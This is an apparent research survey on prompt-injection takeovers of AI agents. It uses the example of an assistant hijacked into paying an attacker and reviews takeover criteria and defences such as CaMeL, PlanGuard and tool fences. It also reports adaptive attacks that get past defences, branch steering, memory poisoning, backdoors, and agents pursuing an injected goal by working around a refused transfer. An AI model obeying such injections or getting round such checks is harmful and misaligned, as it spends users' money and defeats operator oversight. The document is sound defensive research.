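Noninterference requires that nothing Mallory sees depend on the private data, whatever she sends. A useful agent can't meet this requirement. Dongol's example is an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Anyone, including Mallory, can email it, and its reply depends on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing its job. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what the agent may release, but somebody has to write one for each task.

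Let V(s, m) be what Mallory sees of the reference agent. In simplified form, the deployed agent is relatively secure if

whenever O(s₁, m) ≠ O(s₂, m), some text m′ gives V(s₁, m′) ≠ V(s₂, m′)

In the case Dongol calls Meeting Reply, suppose the user is free on either Tuesday or Thursday. Mallory emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. She sees "Tuesday" or "Thursday", so she can tell the two possible calendars apart. The reference agent would ignore this email, but it would have told her the same thing if she had sent a genuine meeting request (m′). The injection has therefore gained her nothing, and the agent is relatively secure.

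In Reset Code, the assistant also has access to a private reset code, and Mallory's email asks it to include the code in its reply. If the agent obeys, she can tell one code from another. No email she could write would make the reference agent reveal the code, so an agent that obeys is not relatively secure.

The agent obeys Mallory in both cases. Dongol acknowledges that the assistant in Meeting Reply violates task authorisation, and the favourable verdict covers only the one injection in the example. Relative security therefore measures what an injection adds to Mallory's knowledge, not whose goal the agent is serving.

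Conversely, an agent can fail the test even though its plan never changes. In one of Dongol's designs, the model that reads Mallory's email has no tools and only drafts a reply, which a fixed plan then sends. The injection gets this model to quote the user's private notes in the draft. The plan runs exactly as intended, but the agent fails the test because the notes reach Mallory.

Letting the reference agent receive a different text makes the test lenient. Suppose the plan lets Mallory guess a secret number and replies whether she was right. For any two possible numbers, some guess would get a different reply for each. An injection that reveals the number outright therefore counts as secure, even though Mallory would have learned only whether her guess was right in a genuine exchange. Dongol's stricter variant, uniform relative security, removes this loophole by choosing the reference agent's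 input without regard to the secret.

Oddly, this criterion also means that removing a permission can make a secure agent insecure. If the plan sends Mallory a report by design, an injection that sends her the same report through a different tool gives her nothing extra. But if the tool that the plan uses is removed, the same injection becomes a leak, because the reference agent can no longer send the report. An agent with no permissions at all passes easily, so its usefulness has to be tested separately.

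Dongol used a proof checker to verify these verdicts and those for other small example agents. But the framework doesn't cover the assistant that pays Alice, for two reasons. First, it covers leaks, not hijackings like the transfer to Mallory, in which the agent acts without revealing anything. Second, it requires a trusted component to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

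Applying the comparison to payments is an inference beyond Dongol's work, and it requires one change. A reference agent ignores commands but still uses outside text as information, so a forged invoice would fool it. If Mallory may choose any text for the reference agent, then obeying an injected order to pay her 400 euros counts as secure, because she could have stolen the same sum with a forgery. That she could have got the same result anyway is a fair defence when a calendar assistant reveals information to her, but a weak one when an agent sends her money. For actions, it makes more sense to give both agents the same text. The reference agent then ignores the injected order but pays the forged invoice, so the comparison distinguishes the two cases, as it should.

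### What makes something a goal?

Unlike relative security, which is defined without mentioning goals, a takeover requires that the attacker's objective become the goal that best explains what the agent is doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of minds supports attributing goals to agents in this way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

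MacDermott and colleagues turn this view into a number. They take a proposed goal, work out what an agent pursuing it would do, and measure how much better this predicts the agent's choices than guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the agent is perfect, they allow for every level of competence and use the one that fits best. For a single choice among n options,

score = average log-probability of the actual choices, as predicted from the goal − log(1/n)

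In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese has an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable, so one also has to check whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

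Several features of this measure carry over to a hijacked agent:

- A goal that is easy to achieve by accident provides little evidence. In a test on a small grid, the score for the stated goal fell as the researchers enlarged the area that counted as success. Likewise, a transfer to Mallory's exact account is much better evidence of her objective than "an email left the company".
- The score depends on what one measures. With a flexible enough set of goals, any agent that behaves consistently can look perfectly directed at its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. An investigator should look at who ends up with the money instead.
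- One can't compute the score from a record of what happened. It requires running the agent's environment under different behaviours, so a log of a single theft isn't enough.

A goal can also fit an agent's behaviour by coincidence. If the user's only supplier is Alice, "pay Alice" and "pay whoever sent the latest invoice" predict the same payments until a second supplier sends an invoice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would keep predicting behaviour after conditions change, but they leave this to future work.

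*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. In its version of the example, the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If somebody starts putting it mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes direction. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly doesn't adjust when the pipe gets wider, so stopping the water isn't its goal.

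A thermostat is harder to classify. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before and makes the room colder. The thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would behave differently only after retraining.

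A backdoor that only triggers a fixed response is like the thermostat, and the goal of getting the money belongs to Mallory and her training process. But a language model can adapt without retraining, because it can read in its context about what has changed. If a backdoored agent learns that the transfer has failed and finds another way to pay Mallory, there is some reason to call the goal the agent's own.

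### A test of which objective comes first

These accounts suggest a way to find out which goal dominates, though neither team proposes it. The tester has to create a conflict between the user's goal and the attacker's, because when the agent can satisfy both, its behaviour doesn't reveal which it would give up.

Suppose the assistant has read Mallory's email and is about to pay both her and Alice. The tester reruns the assistant in a simulated bank with only 400 euros in the account, which covers one payment. If the assistant tries to pay Mallory, the tester has the bank reject the transfer and watches what the assistant does next.

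| What the assistant does | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Pays Alice and drops the transfer to Mallory | The user's task comes first, and Mallory has added a lesser one |
| Tells the user that there isn't enough money for both | The user still has control |
| Tries to pay Mallory, then gives up when the bank refuses | It obeyed a command but doesn't pursue the outcome |
| Tries to pay Mallory, then looks for another way | Mallory's objective has become the working objective |

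The tester should run the test many times and vary the order of the two requests, in case the assistant pays whoever comes first. As a control, a copy of the assistant that has never seen Mallory's text should face the same shortage. The tester should also block a payment to Alice, to check whether the assistant gives up at any obstacle. If it does, it will give up on paying Mallory too, even if it has adopted Mallory's goal. Working around a refusal is therefore strong evidence of a goal, but giving up does little to rule one out.

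Researchers have tested agents with competing goals, though not with an attacker's goal against a user's. Arike and colleagues' study of goal drift (*Technical Report*, 2025) used a simulated stock market in which an agent could pursue profit or low emissions, but the two conflicted. How far an agent strayed from its assigned goal depended partly on how firmly its instructions stated that goal. So a tester investigating a real incident should keep the user's request word for word.

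*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the same kind of agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The old goal remained in their record of past actions, but the researchers also pressured the agents to abandon whichever goal was in force, so the record may not be the only cause. An agent that serves the wrong objective in a conflict could therefore partly be continuing a habit. If Mallory's text started the habit, deleting the text before the rerun may not end it unless the tester also removes the steps that followed from it.

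The conflict test measures which goal has priority, not how much harm the agent does, so it can't establish whether an agent is safe. An assistant that pays Alice first and Mallory with whatever is left would pass, but Mallory would still get 400 euros from any user with 800 euros in the account.

### Corrupted goals and corrupted beliefs

In the case of the forged invoice, Mallory changes what the assistant believes. One can describe the difference with the standard model of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action a that maximises

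Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The sum runs over possible states of the world w, P(w) is how likely the agent thinks each state is, and U(a, w) is how well the action serves its goal in that state. A language model doesn't calculate this sum, but the formula can still help predict what it does. The forged invoice changes P, because the assistant now thinks Mallory's account is Alice's. An injected order to pay Mallory changes U. Either change can produce the same transfer of 400 euros.

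Some research treats corrupting an agent's goal and corrupting its beliefs as separate attacks. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses prompt injection to hijack one agent in a group, and separately alters agents' beliefs by adding false documents to the store they consult. The hijacked agent spreads misinformation to the others, so corrupting one agent's goal can also corrupt other agents' beliefs. *PIPES* (2026) focuses on an attacker who changes the agent's picture of its surroundings by altering one part of a tool's response, while the request, instructions and tools stay the same. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls disinformation written specifically to fool AI agents "botbait", and notes that attackers may combine false content with ordinary prompt injection.

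Giving the agent the truth can show whether an attacker corrupted its belief or its goal. In this test, the assistant learns from a reliable source that the account belongs to Mallory. If it then pays Alice instead, Mallory had corrupted a belief. If it still pays Mallory, she had corrupted the goal.

The user loses the same 400 euros whether the assistant has a false belief or a corrupted goal, but the difference matters for repair, though none of these papers makes that argument. An assistant with a false belief is still pursuing the user's goal. Once it has the right account number, it can find the other payments that relied on the wrong one and help to recover the money. Its report that it paid Alice was mistaken but not written to serve Mallory. If the goal is corrupted, correcting the account number doesn't fix it. The operator has to find and remove whatever is directing the agent,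 and can't rely on the agent's reports or on notes it has written since the attack.

A repair based on the wrong diagnosis can leave the problem in place. If the operator mistakes the forged invoice for an injection and deletes it, the false account number may remain in the list of suppliers. The assistant will keep obeying Mallory if the operator mistakes an injection for a factual error and only corrects the number.

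The line between corrupting an agent's goal and corrupting its beliefs isn't always this clear. Ordinary prompt injection may itself work through a false belief, if the model mistakes Mallory's sentence for the user's. If it were told that the user never wrote the sentence, it might stop. The false memory that the user likes to pay designers through Mallory's account raises the same problem, because it is a claim about the user that the agent acts on as an instruction. A sensible rule is to treat mistakes about what the user wants as corruption of the goal, and mistakes about the rest of the world as corruption of belief. The agent takes its goal from the user, so a false account of the user's wishes gives it a different goal. This rule is a choice of definition, and someone who drew the line elsewhere would classify these cases differently.

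### Seven cases

The table applies five criteria to seven cases. Under the outcome test, a takeover is any run in which the attacker gets what she wanted, and under causal dominance, it is any action that depends more on untrusted content than on the user's request. The reference-agent column uses the version for actions, in which both agents read the same text. "Yes" means the case is a takeover under that criterion or, for authorisation, a violation.

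| Case | Outcome | Causal dominance | Authorisation | Reference agent | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt: an email leads the assistant to try to pay only Mallory, but it mistypes her account number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it looks for another way |
| Both tasks completed: it pays Alice, then obeys an email and pays Mallory | Yes | Yes, for the second payment | Yes | Yes | Depends on whom it pays when money is short |
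| Authorised lookup: it takes Alice's real account number from the contacts | No | Often yes | No | No | No |
| Full delegation: Mallory adds a payment to a list that the user asked it to complete | Yes | Probably yes | No, on a literal reading | No answer, as there is no fixed plan | No conflict, as the user's task includes hers |
| False evidence: it pays a forged invoice | Yes | Probably yes | Yes | No | No, since it pays Alice once it knows the truth |
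| Dormant memory: it has stored Mallory's payment rule but not yet retrieved it | No | No action to score | Yes, for storing the rule as the user's | Yes, if one counts later sessions | Not until the rule comes up |
| Backdoor: a phrase on a real invoice triggers a payment to Mallory | Yes | May blame the invoice | Yes | Yes, if the reference agent has clean weights | Only if it works around obstacles |

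Dongol's framework supports the entry for dormant memory, because its verdicts cover everything an agent might do, not only what it has done. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack in which a web page or document got ChatGPT to store an instruction that later made it send the user's messages to the attacker. The agent fails the test because some later session leaks messages, so we can reject the design before that session takes place.

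The criteria differ most on false evidence. Criteria based on the payment or its causes count it as a takeover, while those based on commands or goals don't. More experiments won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the word "takeover" should cover. In the authorised lookup, by contrast, causal dominance gives the wrong answer.

The criteria suit different jobs. An outcome is easy to check, so it works well for comparing products on a fixed set of attacks. Dominance can serve as an alarm while an agent is running, if false alarms do little harm. Authorisation is the right test for whether a payment should go through, since the user wants to stop a transfer to Mallory whatever caused it. Relative security suits a designer who wants to prove claims about leaks before releasing an agent with a fixed plan. The conflict test takes many reruns, so it is useful mainly after an incident,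 when the operator is working out what to repair.

No source reviewed here offers a single test for a takeover, but one can infer a reasonable one from their work. An attacker has taken over an agent's goal when the agent

1. takes or attempts an action that the user and operator have not authorised,
2. would not have done so without something the attacker corrupted, and
3. still does it when it has the true facts about the world.

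Under this definition, the failed attempt, the payment to both and the backdoor are takeovers. The authorised lookup and full delegation are not, because they fail the first condition, and the forged invoice is not, because it fails the third. A dormant memory is a compromise that hasn't yet become a takeover. The conflict test can show how far a takeover goes, from an extra errand to a new overriding purpose.

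Some conditions are harder to check than others. Giving the agent true facts is easy in a simulation. Checking the second condition for a backdoor requires a cleanly trained model, which an operator who downloaded theirs may not have. The first condition still depends on what the user meant by "complete the to-do list in this file".

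## Which designs prevent a takeover, and how can an agent recover from one?

An operator can protect Alice's payment by training the model to ignore Mallory's email, or by adding software that limits what the assistant can do after reading it. Training interferes little with what the user wants to do, but it protects the payment only if the model does ignore the email. Software limits can hold even when the model follows the email, but they also block some things the user wants.

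### Training the model to rank its sources

The instruction hierarchy settles whose instructions win when they conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, state it as a rule about sets. Begin with every possible response, and go through the roles from the most to the least trusted (system, developer, user, tool). If B is the set of responses still allowed and C the set that would satisfy the next role's instructions, then

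new B = B ∩ C if any response satisfies both, otherwise B stays the same

Ranking instructions by source resolves conflicts between them, but it doesn't define what the user has authorised. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice. If an email says to pay Mallory instead, the agent ignores it because it conflicts with the user's request. If the email says to pay Alice and then Mallory, the agent can follow both instructions, so a literal reading of the ranking rule allows the second payment unless a higher role has ruled out commands from tool results.

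The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format, so that a failure would indicate wrong priorities rather than a lack of ability. For each task, another model wrote a conflicting message from a less trusted role, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result. A short program graded the responses. Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as repeating a password that wasn't confidential, so the model couldn't earn its reward by refusing everything.

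Across 16 benchmarks, the model handled an average of 94.1 per cent of conflicts correctly, up from 84.1 per cent before training. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so those attacks still succeeded about one time in eight. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics, but its win rate in a chat comparison fell from 71 to 66 per cent, a small loss for such large gains. It also reached the top score on an internal test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

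Other models may follow the ranking less well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models' scores fell by about half when instructions conflicted. It also cites evidence that a claim of expertise can override the ranking in deployed models.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

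CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps Mallory's text away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts. For Alice's invoice they would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but can't see the mailbox. It writes a short program: find Alice's invoice, extract the account number and amount, transfer the money, report back.
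2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the account number, a second, quarantined model reads the email. This model has no tools and can only return the values that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records, among other things, where it came from.
5. Before the transfer, a policy (a small function that somebody has written in advance) receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

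Suppose Mallory emails an instruction to make a second payment. The program has no line that makes one, and the quarantined model can't add a line, so the attack fails however convincing the email is.

If the attacker's text instead gets the quarantined model to return her account number as Alice's, the program will try to pay the attacker. Only the policy can stop this, for example by requiring that account numbers come from the user or the user's contacts. The tag shows that this one came from an email. The same policy would stop the forged invoice, which defences that look for commands tend to miss. It would also stop Alice's first genuine invoice until the user confirmed Alice's account. A policy that accepted account numbers from emails would let all of these payments through. CaMeL's design protects the order of the steps, but how well it protects the arguments depends on the policy.

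### What CaMeL costs

He and colleagues compared CaMeL with AttriGuard and recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks the agents completed. The first row gives the results of CaMeL's developers, as reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
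|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, o3 | 84% | 77% |
| He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attack | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under attack | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, no attack | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, under attack | 47.7% | 39.3% |

When nobody is attacking, which is most of the time, an agent using CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended one. Under attack the gap shrinks, and with Gemini it disappears, because attacks also disrupt the undefended agent's work.

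He and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, though their results vary by model. It used nearly eleven times as many input tokens with Gemini and four times as many with Llama. Gemini's average time per task rose from 11 to 165 seconds. CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

The developers don't seem to have replied to these measurements directly, but the disagreement has two likely causes. First, they used o3, a reasoning model, which may be better at writing a whole program in advance. Second, the tool descriptions may have differed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, points out that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. AgentDojo's descriptions don't specify the output format, so the original CaMeL tests added it,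 and a comparison that left it out would underrate CaMeL.

Planning in advance becomes much harder when an agent works through a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who include two of CaMeL's developers, describe a later version of the system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Its planner writes a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

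It also had a weakness that the researchers call branch steering. They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent, following its plan exactly, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy would have been little help, because a click at a given point on the screen can do anything, whereas a transfer always moves money.

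### Checking each step against a clean plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, let the agent read untrusted content and plan as it goes. A separate planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, lists the actions that the request should need. The software then compares each proposed action with the list:

- If the tool and its arguments both match, the action goes ahead.
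- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the action.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time without a defence and never succeeded with PlanGuard. The researchers had told the agent to obey commands in tool results, so that the test would measure the defence and not the model's own caution. Matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27 to 38 per cent of legitimate actions because the agent and the planner often wrote the same argument differently. Adding the judging model cut these false alarms to between 1 and 3.3 per cent.

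Gong and Deng claim that hostile text can't influence the list of expected actions. That is true of text the agent reads during the task, but the list doesn't decide every case. The planner has never seen Alice's invoice, so it can't list her account number, and the judging model must review every payment to her. That model reads the request, the list and the agent's reasoning for the action. If Mallory's email has redirected the agent, its reasoning may support what Mallory wants. InjecAgent has separate sets of user tools and attacker tools, so it probably tests this weakness very little.

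*ActGuard* (2026) argues that even a list of this kind is hard to write at the start, because later steps depend on results that aren't known yet. ActGuard has the agent predict only which tools it might use next, before it sees the result of the current step. A call to a tool it didn't predict then gets closer scrutiny instead of an automatic block. This suits open-ended work better, but the agent bases its prediction on its full context, so an email from Mallory that it read three steps earlier can still affect the prediction, even though her latest one can't.

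### Withdrawing tools: the fence theorem

Software can also take tools away from the agent once it has read something untrusted, which Dongol calls a fence. Dongol proves that if, at the first untrusted read, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the injection can't reveal anything to Mallory that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

The theorem holds for any plan, but under several assumptions:

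- A trusted component fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.
- Each injection triggers a single call, not a whole program.
- When the model obeys doesn't depend on private data or on whether the software refused an earlier call.
- Every read and every call passes through the software, and Mallory can't see refusals.
- Mallory sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

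The list of withdrawn tools has to be complete. Even a tool that only opens web pages can leak an account number if the agent requests a web address containing the number.

The restriction also has to take effect early. In Dongol's examples, the agent reads both an email from Mallory and a private value, and at some point gives up its tool for sending messages.

| Order of steps | What an injection could send to Mallory |
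|---|---|
| Read the email, read the private value, give up the tool | The private value |
| Read the email, give up the tool, read the private value | Anything private already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
| Give up the tool, read the email, read the private value | Nothing |

In the first two cases, the model might obey the email after reading it but before losing the tool.

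An early fence blocks a good deal of useful work. The assistant gets Alice's account number from an invoice, but it has lost the transfer tool by the time it has read it, so it can tell the user what Alice is owed but can't pay her. Dongol's theorem covers only leaks, but withdrawing the transfer tool also prevents payments to Mallory, because without it the assistant can't transfer money to anyone.

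Changing the order of the work can sometimes avoid this. If the user supplies the account number and the amount, the assistant can pay first and read its email afterwards. Dongol shows that order also matters when an agent is limited to one message per run. An agent that sends its message before reading has no message left for Mallory to use. If it reads first, her injection can use up the limit, and the software then blocks the message that the user wanted.

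Giving the tools back is risky too. An assistant that handles one email after another needs its sending tool again for each one. If it gets the tool back while the previous email is still in its context, malicious instructions in that email can still take effect. Dongol's solution is to restore tools only at the start of a fresh session, after clearing everything the model retained from untrusted content.

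### Approving exact calls and labelling data

If the user approves the action, the assistant can still use a tool after reading the invoice, but the approval should specify exactly what the tool will do. If the user agrees to a reply to Alice and the software records this as permission to use the sending tool once, an injection can make the assistant use that permission to send private data to Mallory instead. The reply to Alice then never goes out. If the permission covers only the exact recipient and text, the software blocks the message to Mallory. Similarly, the user should approve a transfer of 400 euros to a particular account rather than an unspecified transfer.

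Dongol proves that approving exact calls prevents leaks through the content of messages, though a small leak through their timing remains. The proof relies on Dongol's assumption that the user's approval is trustworthy, but the assistant may propose Mallory's account number and the user may approve it without checking. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval make this mistake more likely.

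Information-flow labels reduce the number of requests by tracking where data came from. FIDES, a system from 2025, labels content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The basic rule for trust is

trust(result) = lowest trust among everything used to produce it

An account number from the user's contacts would have high trust, and one from an email would have low trust. A number that a model chose after reading both would also have low trust, even if it was correct. The software can then let payments to high-trust numbers through and ask the user only about the others.

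Labels can miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan sends Mallory a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Neither digit is private, so both pass the check. But her injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the digit reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also labelling values according to the decisions that led to them. Dongol hasn't yet analysed that mode.

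Strict labels can also stop an agent from completing its task. Dongol proves that one agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but only because the software blocks every reply, including the honest one.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers chose before they saw the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks against twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that the revised attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, including Meta-SecAlign, where they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

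He and colleagues used a modified version of the same method in their adaptive tests of AttriGuard and its rivals. The attack success rate against PromptArmor, which has a language model remove suspicious instructions, rose from zero to 29.5 per cent with Gemini and 41.0 per cent with Llama. Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 1.6 to 24.6 per cent. The earlier study reported 96 per cent, so two adaptive tests of the same defence can give very different results.

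Nearly all of these defences rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text. There is less evidence about rules that ordinary software enforces. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task, so the adaptive attack disguised the attacker's action as a routine, already authorised step.

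| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, probably because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, against one handwritten attack, and they work for a company building a similar product. The defence also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Nobody seems to have run an equally thorough adaptive test on CaMeL.

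*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. But a payment check is harder to get right than this filter, because the filter's developers could know which secrets to look for, while nobody can list every account that Mallory might open.

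Software that depends on a model for its information isn't automatically safer. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks the flow of data between agents and uses a language model to reconstruct part of what happened. Attacks that hid or split up the evidence succeeded 20.9 to 24.5 per cent of the time.

A design that works well in one setting does not always work in another. *INFUSE* (October 2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command shell. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks on any of five models. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the paper gives figures. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but rules for general-purpose commands, like rules for clicks on a screen, may be hard to write.

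### What a fixed plan leaves exposed

Even if Mallory can't change the plan, she may be able to supply values it uses, such as the account number or the answer to a question that determines which branch the plan takes. Labels and approvals can protect these values, but they cause more interruptions.

An agent's beliefs are harder to protect than its goal. If Mallory gets her account number into the user's list of contacts under Alice's name, CaMeL will label the number as trusted. It will then run the right program, pass the policy check and pay her. Only checking the number against an independent source would expose the error.

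The planner may also be compromised. Its tool definitions could contain Mallory's false rule about supplier payments, and it would then write her account number into the plan before reading any email. PlanGuard's planner reads the same definitions, so its list of expected actions would include the payment. Dongol's proofs exclude poisoned tools for this reason.

If Mallory's goal is in the planner's weights, isolation helps only when the trigger is in the invoice, which the planner never sees. If the user happens to type the trigger, the planner could put a payment to Mallory in the plan. The software would presumably trust her account number because it came from the planner. A policy that allowed payments only to known accounts would still block the payment.

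Finally, some tasks can't have a fixed plan because their steps are in untrusted text, such as when a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES. The operator has to either let the list determine only which of a few harmless actions the agent takes, or ask the user to approve each item.

### Recovering from a takeover

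Suppose the assistant has paid Alice, then obeyed an email and sent 400 euros to Mallory. Nobody seems to have tested a complete recovery procedure, but the evidence on individual steps supports the following order.

1. Stop privileged actions. The operator withdraws the tools for transfers, messages, web requests and writing to memory. The agent can't be trusted to stop by itself, and any of these tools could do further harm. Recovering the money is a matter for the bank.
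2. Find the entry point. The operator saves a full copy of the run and looks for the first text that changed what the agent did, usually starting with the last thing it read before the unexpected step. If no text explains the change, the cause may be in a tool's code or the model's weights.
3. Remove the text and everything the agent derived from it. This includes the agent's later reasoning, summaries and plans.
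4. Restore memory and tools. The operator returns the memory store to a copy from before the attack, or deletes the false entry along with any later notes based on it. Tools go back to versions that somebody has checked.
5. Plan again from the user's request. A new session starts with the user's original words, not the agent's account of them. The new plan has to take completed steps from the bank's records, or the assistant may pay Alice twice.

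The operator should return the tools only in the new session. Dongol's analysis of restored tools applies here too, because Mallory's email can hijack the agent again if it is still in the session. The operator also has to clean the memory first, because a new session doesn't protect an agent that loads the false memory.

### Removing the agent's own reasoning

Deleting Mallory's email may not be enough, because the agent has made notes based on it. It might have written that the supplier's account has changed and that the next step is to pay the new one. The model treats these notes as its own conclusions, so they can lead it to make the same payment after the email is gone.

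CausalArmor deals with this by masking, which replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the flagged tool result with a neutral placeholder. It also cleans the tool result itself. The cleaning model receives the user's request and the definition of the tool the agent was about to use, which helps it distinguish instructions from facts.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by switching the masking off:

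| | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.29% | 1.75% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 75.1% | 74.6% |

Masking prevented about five sixths of the attacks that still succeeded after cleaning, with no loss of completed tasks. The absolute difference is small because cleaning had already stopped most attacks. The figures are averages over several models and kinds of attack and come from CausalArmor's own developers.

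The test also covers only the easiest kind of recovery, in which the software catches a bad action before it happens. After a completed takeover, the context contains the agent's earlier tool calls as well as its reasoning. The agent may treat an earlier payment to Mallory as a precedent. In the experiments on goal drift, some agents kept to an old goal while their past actions were still in context. In that case a new session is safer than masking, though the agent has to repeat some of its work.

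Kim and colleagues note that masking makes a run harder to debug. The reasoning hidden from the agent may be the best evidence of how Mallory's email affected it, so the operator needs to save a copy before the software masks it.

If the cause was a backdoor, clearing the context and planning again won't remove it, because the new session uses the same weights. The next invoice with the trigger can make the agent pay Mallory again. The operator has to keep the transfer tool switched off, or limit it to accounts the user has confirmed, until they replace the model.
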